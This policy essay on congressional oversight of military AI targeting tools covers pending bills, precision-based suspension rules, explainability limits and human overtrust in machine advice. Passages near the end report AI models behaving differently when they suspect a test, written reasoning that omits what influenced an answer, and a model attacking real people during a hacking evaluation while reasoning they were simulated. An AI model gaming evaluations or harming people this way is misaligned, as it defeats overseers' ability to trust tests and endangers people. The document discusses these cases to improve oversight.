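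Schiff's bill has the best testing terms. It is the only one that would require a realistic civilian presence in tests, and it would also have testers examine how people and software work together. Testing them together could show that reviewers approve nearly everything, which a test of the software alone would miss. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) calls for design and testing features that help people understand and supervise a system. According to Just Security, it would also require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, which investigators would need to find out why a strike went wrong.

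Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that a House bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, rather than set an accuracy threshold. Missile defense would be exempt. The military could apply this rule immediately, even to an untested system. However, the check depends on the accuracy of the second source, and the outdated database entry for the school in Minab might have counted as one.

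### The 2027 defense authorization act

The Senate Armed Services Committee used much of this material in its draft of the 2027 NDAA. The draft was the committee's first attempt to regulate in this area, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Section 1647 largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, including its reviews before development and fielding, and adds Kelly's requirement of "ultimate human responsibility". Commanders or operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and understand the setting it operates in. The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). Kelly voted against it over the cost and the Iran war.

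Slotkin had told NOTUS, for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected her bill to be in the draft from the start, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The committee included her three bans, on certain uses of AI in nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and lethal force, but left out the waiver. Just Security considers this version stronger because the secretary couldn't set aside the ban on lethal force. But the comparison with human error rates was a condition of the waiver, so the committee's version left that out too. The ban on lethal force now depends on the "appropriate" level of human judgment, and neither Just Security nor Arms Control Today mentions a required error rate in its account of section 1647.

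In other parts of the draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee demanded briefings. Section 1629 would withhold 15 percent of the money for Alpha-1, a development program connected with the Pentagon's AI office, until the office's chief gave a briefing on plans for a data platform. Section 1643 would require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI service. The required topics include the number of users, the length of their prompts and how often they ask follow-up questions, but not how often the answers are right. Section 1645 comes closer to what a suspension rule would need, because it would require the Pentagon to brief Congress on its ability to monitor AI systems in real time for malfunction or enemy manipulation. The first briefing would be due in March 2028.

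The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill 44 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Section 1502 would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Section 1524 would extend Directive 3000.09 to targeting support systems and calls for requirements on testing, traceability and human intervention. The House version covers the software that matters most but lets the Pentagon write the standard, which the department could later loosen without Congress's approval.

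The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared it with the Senate committee's version. On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee released a text that it presented as final. The Senate released a version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a stopgap funding bill. The defense bill was not yet law at that point, so sections 1647, 1502 and 1524 could still be changed or dropped.

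The December text from the U.S. House of Representatives does include some provisions on testing. It keeps the Senate committee's section on improving the alternative testing pathway and has a section on the test director's deputies and the "availability of annual reports", apparently a response to the removal of those reports from the office's website. The research part of the Senate committee's draft limited travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, but the same part of the December text does not.

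If the final act requires only tests, the Pentagon could keep using a system that failed one. To prevent that, Congress would have to specify what happens after a failure.

### A rule for a tool that fails in snow

Suppose the military already uses a tool that finds military vehicles in drone video and recommends them as targets, and Congress sets a minimum precision of 90 percent for that task. At least nine in ten of the objects the tool flags must then be military vehicles. The rule covers only this task, so a unit could still use the same software to count trucks in its own depot.

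Precision suits a suspension rule better than recall because a tool with low precision puts the wrong objects on a target list. A tool with low recall misses vehicles, which may make it a waste of money, but analysts can keep looking for them. To measure precision, testers would have to use combat settings and a realistic mix of military and civilian vehicles.

The test director's staff check the tool's flags in three kinds of weather:

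| Condition | Flags checked | Correct | Precision | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 376 | 94% | 92–96% | Use continues |
| Snow | 200 | 150 | 75% | 69–80% | Recommendations stop |
| Fog | 60 | 55 | 92% | 83–97% | More testing needed |

The ranges leave a 5 percent chance of error at each end. Clear weather and snow are easy to decide because each range lies entirely on one side of the 90 percent standard. In fog, the tool scored above the standard, but with only 60 flags, its true precision could be as low as 83 percent.

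The law has to say whether a tool can be used only after tests show that it meets the standard, or until the test director shows that it falls short. That rule decides whether the tool is suspended when a test is too small to show either. A new tool should have to be shown to meet the standard first. For one already in use, Congress could allow a limited period, perhaps 60 days, in which analysts use another source to confirm every flag the tool raises in fog while testers collect more footage. If the program office doesn't supply the footage by then, the tool's recommendations would stop.

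A yearly test can't catch everything, so the rule also needs a trigger based on actual use. Each month, analysts who can't see the tool's labels could check 100 of its flags, chosen at random. If more than ten errors led to suspension, in line with the 90 percent standard, a tool with a true precision of 94 percent would be suspended by chance at least once in about 37 percent of years. Setting the trigger at 13 or more errors would cut that to about 8 percent of years, and a drop to 75 percent precision would still almost certainly lead to suspension in the first month. However, a tool with a true precision of 85 percent would pass about one monthly check in four.

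The suspension in this example is partial, since the tool stops recommending targets in snow but continues in clear weather. Someone has to decide what counts as snow, and a commander who wants to use the tool will be tempted to call a light covering clear. A fixed definition would help, such as snow on more than a tenth of the ground in view. The software could also switch off its own recommendations and log when it did so.

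Before troops could use the tool in snow again, it would have to pass the same test on footage its developers had never seen. The law should set a deadline for the test, as with a funding condition. Suppose the developers retrain the tool, and 372 of its next 400 flags in snow are correct. That is 93 percent, and the low end of the plausible range is just above the standard. But the same update lowers precision in clear weather from 94 to 86 percent. A rule that treats the new version as already approved would let troops use it in clear weather too, where it is less precise than the old one. If each version needs its own approval for each weather condition, units could use the new version in snow and the old one in clear weather.

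Congress would probably need to include a waiver, since the rules on landmines and cluster munitions were loosened after the military said it needed the weapons. It could limit the waiver to one condition and 30 days, end it when the software changes, and require the secretary to sign it personally. The notice to Congress should state the measured precision, so that a secretary who wants to keep using the tool in snow would have to acknowledge in writing that about one in four of its recommendations is wrong.

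### Congress's rules and the president's command

The Constitution lets Congress "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces" and makes the president commander in chief. No court has decided how these powers apply to targeting software.

Congress has the better legal case when it sets a general rule. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a ship sailing from a French port. The president had ordered such seizures, but Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to French ports. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when acting against the will of Congress. In 2008, the legal scholars David Barron and Martin Lederman reviewed two centuries of disputes over wartime statutes and found little early support for the idea that presidents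 may disregard such laws.

Defenders of presidential power often cite Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". They argue that a commander has to choose weapons quickly and with secret information, which 535 legislators can't do. Presidents have also kept the dispute unresolved by signing laws while reserving the right not to follow them. When Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, for example, President George W. Bush said he would interpret the ban consistently with his authority as commander in chief.

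A standard that a system must meet before purchase or first use is the easiest to defend legally, because Congress also has the power to raise armies and pay for them. A law ordering Central Command to stop using Maven during a particular battle would look much more like conducting a campaign. The snow rule falls between these, because Congress would write it in advance for the whole force but it would take effect during operations. A narrow emergency waiver would make the rule easier to defend in court and more acceptable to commanders.

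Congress must also choose who decides whether a system meets the standard. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the head of the GAO the final say over automatic budget cuts. The Court reasoned that this official can't carry out the laws because Congress can remove him. If the GAO could suspend use of a targeting tool, the Pentagon would surely cite this case. The test director works for the executive branch and could lawfully make the decision, but the president can dismiss the director. Congress could have the test director decide and the GAO audit the evidence, though the decision would then rest with a less independent judge.

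The Coons-Reed exemption has a more serious legal defect. The secretary could exempt an unsupervised weapon only if none of the four congressional defense committees objected within 30 days, so a majority of any one committee could block the exemption. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar arrangement in *INS v. Chadha*, the ruling that also keeps committees from vetoing spending plans. Immigration law allowed the attorney general to let a deportable person stay unless either chamber of Congress objected, and the House had objected in the case of Jagdish Chadha. The Court ruled that Congress can change someone's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A single committee has an even weaker claim to such a power than a whole chamber.

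Supporters of these vetoes answer that Congress didn't have to offer the exemption, so it should be free to attach a condition. Justice Byron White made a similar argument in his dissent in *Chadha*, calling the veto an important way for Congress to control the powers it hands over, but the majority rejected that argument. Congress has still passed hundreds of such clauses since, as the political scientist Louis Fisher has documented, and agencies often respect them.

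A court could also strike down the clause in a way that weakens Congress. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If a court did the same here, the secretary could exempt unsupervised weapons after notifying the committees and waiting 30 days. Congress could avoid this by requiring a joint resolution, passed by both chambers and signed by the president, to approve each exemption. Approval would take longer, but if Congress did nothing, the weapon would stay under the ordinary rules.

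### Arguments against thresholds, and replies

In wartime, commanders may need a fix within hours. When Maven struggled in Ukraine in 2022, companies retrained its algorithms overnight. A rule requiring weeks of testing would have delayed the improved version. Congress could let units use an urgent update immediately, provided that an analyst confirms each recommendation with another source until testing is finished. That would slow targeting, though less than withholding the update. A unit with no other source would need the waiver.

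One objection to such standards is that rivals may not accept similar limits. Senator Slotkin's office replies that the United States must win the AI race with China and needs limits on military AI to do it. That is more of a slogan than an argument. A better argument is that firing at the wrong vehicles wastes missiles and warns the enemy, so a precision standard often requires what a competent commander wants anyway. The standard conflicts with the commander's needs when a late decision is worse than a wrong one, as when dozens of missiles are approaching a ship. That is presumably why the Beyer bill exempts missile defense. The Coons-Reed bill exempts certain supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks.

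A public suspension could also reveal that the software fails to detect tanks in snow, and an enemy could then move its tanks when it snows. Congress can publish the rule and keep the test results secret, as it already does with classified annexes. Even then, an enemy may work out from US strikes what the software fails to detect, and it could do that without any suspension.

A fixed number can go out of date. If most tools reach 99 percent by 2029, a 90 percent standard would still let the worst of them pass. Slotkin's comparison with trained people avoids a fixed number, but it could become easier to meet each year, because analysts who rely on software may lose the skill of finding targets themselves. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate's draft NDAA includes a proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton to study how AI affects such skills. Congress could set a minimum threshold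 in law, let the test director raise it and require a new vote after three years. Officials could then tighten the standard as the technology improved, but they couldn't lower the minimum without a change in the law.

Developers will also train their software to pass. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A targeting contractor could get a similarly misleading result without cheating, by tuning a model to last year's test footage. Testers can respond by keeping their footage secret and replacing it for each test. The monthly checks of real flags matter even more, because a contractor can't prepare for footage that nobody has recorded yet. But collecting secret footage costs money, and the test director's office has lost most of its staff.

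The hardest objection to answer is that people may do worse than the tool they replace. Suppose analysts working alone in snow are right about 70 percent of the vehicles they pick, while the tool is right about 75 percent. Suspending the tool would raise the error rate from 25 to 30 percent. But if the analysts worked more slowly, making 100 picks a day instead of 400, they would make 30 wrong recommendations instead of 100. They would also find only 70 real targets instead of 300, and if the other 230 vehicles were shelling a town, the suspension could lead to more civilian deaths than it prevented.

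Testers should therefore measure the analysts' accuracy in the same snow before Congress or the Pentagon assumes that people are safer. A milder suspension may also work better than switching the tool off. The tool could continue to flag vehicles in snow, but strikes would require confirmation from a second source. If that check removed 80 percent of the wrong flags and kept 90 percent of the right ones, 270 right flags and 20 wrong ones would remain each day. Precision would be 93 percent, better than the analysts or the tool alone, as long as the second source didn't make the same mistakes as the tool.

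## What oversight can learn when the system's reasoning cannot be inspected

Even a targeting tool with 93 percent precision gets about one recommendation in 14 wrong. If the military bombs a building because of one of those mistakes, Congress will want to know why, and the tool's test scores can't show that. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former government lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that in such cases even the responsible officials may not know why.

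### Deeks's two boxes

The first black box is secrecy. Officials base many national security decisions on classified information, so Congress, the courts and the public have trouble finding out what the government did and whether it was lawful. Most people inside the government can't see much either. In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a Lawfare podcast about the book, Deeks gave the example of a Justice Department lawyer who has clearance for a case about nuclear secrets but not for a counterterrorism operation.

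Secrecy is the first black box that oversight faces, and AI is the second. Officials can see what the software recommended, but often neither they nor the engineers who built it can find out how it arrived at the recommendation. Ordinarily, a committee that gets past the secrecy can question an official who knows the reasons for a decision, but with AI, the official may not know them.

Deeks mostly proposes changes to procedure, expecting that people who disagree about which AI systems the government should have may still agree on how it should decide. The main proposal is a law modeled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve each operation in writing and inform Congress. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that the president would similarly have to sign off on the use of high-risk AI. Deeks would also ban AI from nuclear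 command and control and create a joint committee on AI. Deeks wrote in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article published before the book, that this committee should have permanent staff and could serve as an in-house think tank. Allies and technology companies could act as further checks, because the government needs their help and they sometimes see what it is doing.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center wrote the most detailed review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). She points out that rules on notifying Congress assume separate, identifiable actions, but AI that supports battlefield command may run all day. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents warrant a notice. Patel also asks whether members and their staff could evaluate the information if they got it, and doubts that companies lobbying for more military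 AI would restrain the government. Deeks has also grown more pessimistic about the companies, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon in 2026 and lost its contract.

A presidential signature would establish who had allowed the military to use a system like Maven, but it would do little to explain one strike among thousands. To understand a single strike, Congress has to treat secrecy and opacity differently, because it can require officials to hand over a classified log but not to give reasons that nobody knows.

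### Why was this building struck?

Suppose a US aircraft destroys a building that turns out to have been a clinic. A nine-year-old database entry listed it as a militia headquarters. Drone video showed two pickup trucks outside, which an image-recognition model labeled as military vehicles. A language model combined the video and the entry into a short summary that called the building a probable command post. An analyst saw the summary with a confidence score of 91 percent and forwarded it, and an officer approved the strike after 40 seconds.

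A log could show which database entry and video frames the software used, and when the entry was last updated. It couldn't show changes that nobody had recorded, such as the militia moving out. It also couldn't show which training images had taught the model to treat these pickup trucks as military vehicles, because training combines the effects of all the images in the same set of numbers. Patel notes that government lawyers will find it even harder to trace training data when contractors do the training.

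The military could keep the model's labels, its score and the full text of its summary. Investigators could also rerun the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun wouldn't prove much. But suppose the model calls the building a probable command post in 92 of 100 reruns with the nine-year-old entry, and in only 11 of 100 without it. That would clearly show that the entry influenced the summary, but not why the model gave it so much weight.

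The analyst may have seen much less information than the software had. A screen recording could show whether the entry's date was visible or whether the analyst needed to click to see it and didn't. It could not show whether an analyst who had the date on the screen noticed it.

The log could record which officer gave the approval, when, and any legal advice the officer received, but not how carefully the officer considered the decision. Forty seconds might be enough for someone who had studied the building all week, but far too little for someone seeing it for the first time. Investigators would have to interview the officer, who might not remember one approval among hundreds.

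In this case, Congress could learn most of what it needs to know from the records. An outdated entry led to the recommendation, the screen did not show how old the entry was, and the officer approved the recommendation quickly. The military could fix all three problems without understanding how the model works internally.

Being unable to inspect the model's reasoning is a bigger problem if there was no old entry and the model picked out the clinic from video alone. Investigators might try hundreds of changes to the video without finding one that explains the mistake. They then wouldn't know which other buildings the model is likely to get wrong, so the military couldn't remove those buildings from its target list.

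### Why the output can't be read back into reasons

The owner of a neural network can see the numbers inside it. An image enters the network as a list of numbers for the brightness and color of each point. Each unit, or "neuron", multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the results and passes on a new number. After many layers, the network produces a score for "military vehicle". Engineers can print out each multiplication, but there may be billions of them, and none is labeled with a reason.

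Training sets these weights automatically, and nobody decides what any of them should mean. Rozenshtein told Deeks that one can't point to the neuron that activates when the system identifies a person in drone footage as a terrorist. Some neurons respond to something recognizable, such as wheels, but the score depends on the combined output of thousands of them.

Investigators can learn about a system by changing its inputs and watching the output, although the results can mislead. Suppose a model flags a building only if there are trucks outside and a database lists it as a headquarters. Removing either input makes the flag disappear, so each looks like the decisive reason. If either input is instead enough on its own, removing them one at a time changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Investigators could discover this by testing combinations, but 20 inputs that can each be present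 or absent have more than a million combinations, and a single drone image has far more than 20 inputs.

Some software shows users a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some of the methods still produced very similar maps, which mostly outlined the objects in the picture. An analyst who saw a bright outline around a truck might therefore take it as evidence of the model's reasons when it showed little more than the truck's shape.

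Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, has gone much further since then. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which a version of Claude produced its answers. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze.

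By November 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability tools to review models before release. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with these tools examined each test transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly certain internal states had affected the model's behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43 percent of the transcripts the readings connected a concrete choice to signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much treating situations as tests had changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

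Tools like these could supply leads for a targeting investigation. They might show that a model had internally represented the clinic as a medical building and still recommended it as a target. They can't yet fully explain why the model recommended it. The Pentagon would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which a vendor may not want to share.

Deeks told Rozenshtein that, as far as a non-engineer could tell, making a system more explainable tends to make it less effective. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for well-structured data, models simple enough for people to read are often about as accurate as black boxes. Both could be right about different parts of Maven. Finding trucks in video probably requires a large neural network, but matching an approved target to an aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike may not. Congress could reasonably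 ask the Pentagon to do the matching with a formula that people can inspect.

### The reasons a model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the text is also output from the network and can leave out factors that influenced the answer. For example, it could list the trucks, the guards and the radio traffic as the reasons for recommending the building but omit something else that affected the recommendation.

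Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favors it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In experiments published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

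Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. The worst model acknowledged the hint that had changed its answer in 39.7 percent of cases, and the best did so in 89.9 percent. Training methods predicted how often a model acknowledged hints better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency.

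Where the models wrote their admissions mattered even more. In a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An officer who reads only the final summary would miss most of these admissions. If the military keeps only one of the two, it should keep the working notes.

These percentages come from exam questions rather than target lists, and they vary with the method used to classify cases. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, the same pattern could plausibly occur in a targeting cell. An analyst might type "probably militia" into the request, and the model might return the same label with an explanation that cites only the trucks. The officer who reads it would believe that the analyst and the model had reached the same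 conclusion independently, when the model had copied the analyst.

A model's written reasoning has some value as evidence, since each new word depends partly on the words before it. On a hard problem, the model may need to write out its reasoning to reach the answer. The title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that the difficulty of a task affects how much the written reasoning contributes. Some researchers also argue that this reasoning can help reveal dangerous behavior even when it leaves things out. Investigators should treat it as evidence that may be wrong and check it against reruns.

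British investigators did something similar after a security incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how investigators recreated the situation in simulations and ran the model again. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. Its answers to questions were a poor guide to what it would do. The investigators learned this because they could recreate the original conditions. Pentagon investigators could do the same only if someone had saved the model and its inputs.

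### When a model suspects a test

If a committee can't find out why a system produces its outputs, it can ask for test results instead. Those results are a guide to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. An image-recognition model may fail in new conditions, but it can't detect that it is being tested. Language models can detect signs of a test, such as invented place names or an oddly tidy scenario, and may act differently as a result.

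Suppose a sound model passes a safety test 95 percent of the time. A flawed model would pass only 20 percent of the time if it behaved as it does in real use. A pass is then strong evidence, because the sound model is almost five times as likely to produce it. Now suppose the flawed model recognizes the test in nine runs out of ten and behaves like the sound one in those runs. Its chance of passing is:

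0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, or 87.5 percent

The sound model is now only about 1.09 times as likely to pass as the other, so the result barely helps to tell them apart. Repeating the test wouldn't help much either, because the model could recognize the repeats too.

Models already commonly recognize when they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Considering the possibility is different from believing it, and neither proves that the model behaved better as a result. But the trend worries the institute. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they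 had anticipated.

A model could also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real people as simulated. Nobody has reported this error in a targeting system, but it would be dangerous there because a model that mistook a war for an exercise might recommend strikes it would otherwise advise against.

Testers can reduce the problem by using old operational data instead of invented scenarios. They can also run the same case with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results, which would measure the effect that cheema wanted Anthropic to report. Neither method gives certainty, so oversight depends more on people who check the system after it goes into use. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats auditing before use, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards as separate parts of oversight. Most of the testing rules in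 the 2026 bills concern auditing before use.

### People who approve machine advice

Having a person approve each strike protects civilians only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Officials usually cite this approval in response to worries about opacity.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a series of images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

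The robot's advice contained no information about the right answer, yet people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed with them. They had been right in 72.1 percent of trials at first, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They still used some judgment, because reversing right and wrong answers equally often would have lowered their accuracy to about 46 percent.

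The researchers deliberately made the task hard and say they weren't trying to model real targeting procedures. People were most likely to give in when they were unsure, and unlike a trained analyst, who can replay the video, they had to rely on their memory of a glimpse lasting less than a second.

A newer experiment used future Army officers and found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. To measure deference to AI, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants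 could check the advice against a guide.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as sex and skill at the task. The two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, the cadets in 44.4 percent of all the trials counted and the civilians in 45.1 percent. Training may therefore make people less likely to accept bad advice without making them more likely to accept good advice.

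The experiment can't establish that West Point's training made the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before any training. The cadets also classified ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. An officer in the tenth hour of a shift, with hundreds of proposals waiting, may be less careful.

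Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, counting both human and AI advisers. That would be sensible in real life, where tested systems should be more accurate, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. This should worry anyone who wants Congress to certify targeting software, because a system that passes a 90 percent threshold may get less scrutiny when its recommendations are wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

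*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, is more reassuring. None of the participants with a robot adviser described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may defer without noticing, and they may be more willing to defer to a computer about what is in a photograph than about whether to sacrifice someone.

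The experiments suggest a way to measure deference in a real targeting cell. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so the researchers could tell when the advice had changed it. The military could do the same with a random sample of targets, perhaps one in 50, by having an analyst judge the raw video before the software's label appears. It could also include recommendations in targeting exercises that the organizers know are wrong, much as airport security computers occasionally insert fake images of weapons to test whether screeners notice them. If reviewers approve 80 percent of the wrong recommendations, a low override rate is not evidence that the software is good.

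### Are people any easier to understand?

Rozenshtein objected to Deeks that people also give false reasons for what they do, often without knowing it. Psychologists have good evidence for this. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. An officer who explains an approval months later may also sincerely give the wrong reason.

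Deeks replied that Congress can call in a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, which would be harder with a machine. Congress didn't get very far with Hegseth in April, but a committee can also question the secretary's subordinates, compare their accounts and punish a lie. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planning by a human staff also has built-in checks, because many planners with different expertise take part. Some of them will have argued about the target and can describe that argument afterwards.

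Investigators can run a machine repeatedly with a single detail changed, but they cannot rerun an officer's decision without the old database entry. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a related argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), writing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions if the law requires their owners to keep the data and records of their design choices.

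Records can also expose human error. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, but the ship's recorded data showed that it had been climbing. Without the recording, investigators would have had to rely on the crew's sincere but mistaken memories. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output.

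The objection is therefore a good argument against banning a system merely because it can't explain itself, since few officers could meet that standard either. But it doesn't justify failing to keep logs. A model's flaws also affect every command that uses it, whereas analysts tend to have different blind spots.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. US law requires the maker of a new drug to show in well-controlled studies that the drug works, but not to explain how. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI deserves similar treatment, because careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. At the panel on Deeks's book, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI that is generally accurate really differs in kind from the secret techniques that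 intelligence agencies already use.

The comparison is strong but limited. A commander who chooses a well-tested black box over a less accurate method that everyone understands could save lives. Explanations can also be wrong, and medicine has a long history of useless treatments supported by convincing theories.

But a drug stays the same after its trial, while developers may replace a targeting model every few months. Unlike aspirin, the model also faces an enemy trying to make it fail. Antibiotics are a closer parallel, because bacteria evolve resistance to them and doctors have to keep checking whether they still work.

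Drug regulators also continue to receive evidence after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors can report what happens to their patients, but people near a bombed building often have nobody who will report to the Pentagon, and the military may never learn that it hit the wrong building. Approving targeting software based on its results makes sense only if somebody keeps collecting them.

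### Records to ask for

Six kinds of record would let a committee ask questions that officials can answer without knowing why a model produced a given output. Senator Kelly's bill would require some record-keeping on targeting decisions, but its usefulness for oversight would depend on the details of that requirement.

| Record | What to keep | What a committee could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and its test history | Whether anyone had tested the version that recommended the target |
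| Inputs | The images, database entries and requests the model received, with dates | Whether old or wrong information affected the recommendation |
| Confidence shown | The score and summary on the reviewer's screen | Whether targets with a score of 90 percent were right 90 percent of the time |
| Review time | When the reviewer opened the proposal, what they looked at and when they decided | How many approvals took only a few seconds |
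| Overrides | Each proposal that a reviewer rejected or changed, with the reason | Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes |
| Later-confirmed errors | Strikes and rejections that turned out to be wrong, and how the military found out | How often the whole process fails in use |

The military should give each proposal a number that appears in all six records. Otherwise, a committee might learn that 2 percent of strikes were wrong and that 10 percent of approvals took under ten seconds, but not whether the wrong strikes were among those approved that quickly.

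The military will always undercount errors if it investigates only when journalists or relatives complain. It would do better to pick strikes at random and investigate them all equally. Suppose investigators examine 300 strikes that officers approved in under 30 seconds and 300 that took longer. They find 24 mistakes in the first group and nine in the second, or 8 percent and 3 percent. If speed made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

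Even then, haste might not be the cause. Officers may have approved moving targets more quickly, and those targets may also be harder to identify. The committee could check by comparing only strikes on buildings. It could also ask for the files on the 24 mistakes to see whether the mistakes involved the same model version or the same old database.

Keeping all these records has drawbacks. Video takes up a lot of storage, and an enemy who stole the logs would learn what the software misses. Reviewers who know someone is timing them may leave a proposal open while they do something else. The Pentagon could keep full records for every strike and for a random sample of rejected proposals, and delete the rest after a few months. It should also save a working copy of each model version it has used in combat, because investigators can't rerun a model the contractor has replaced.
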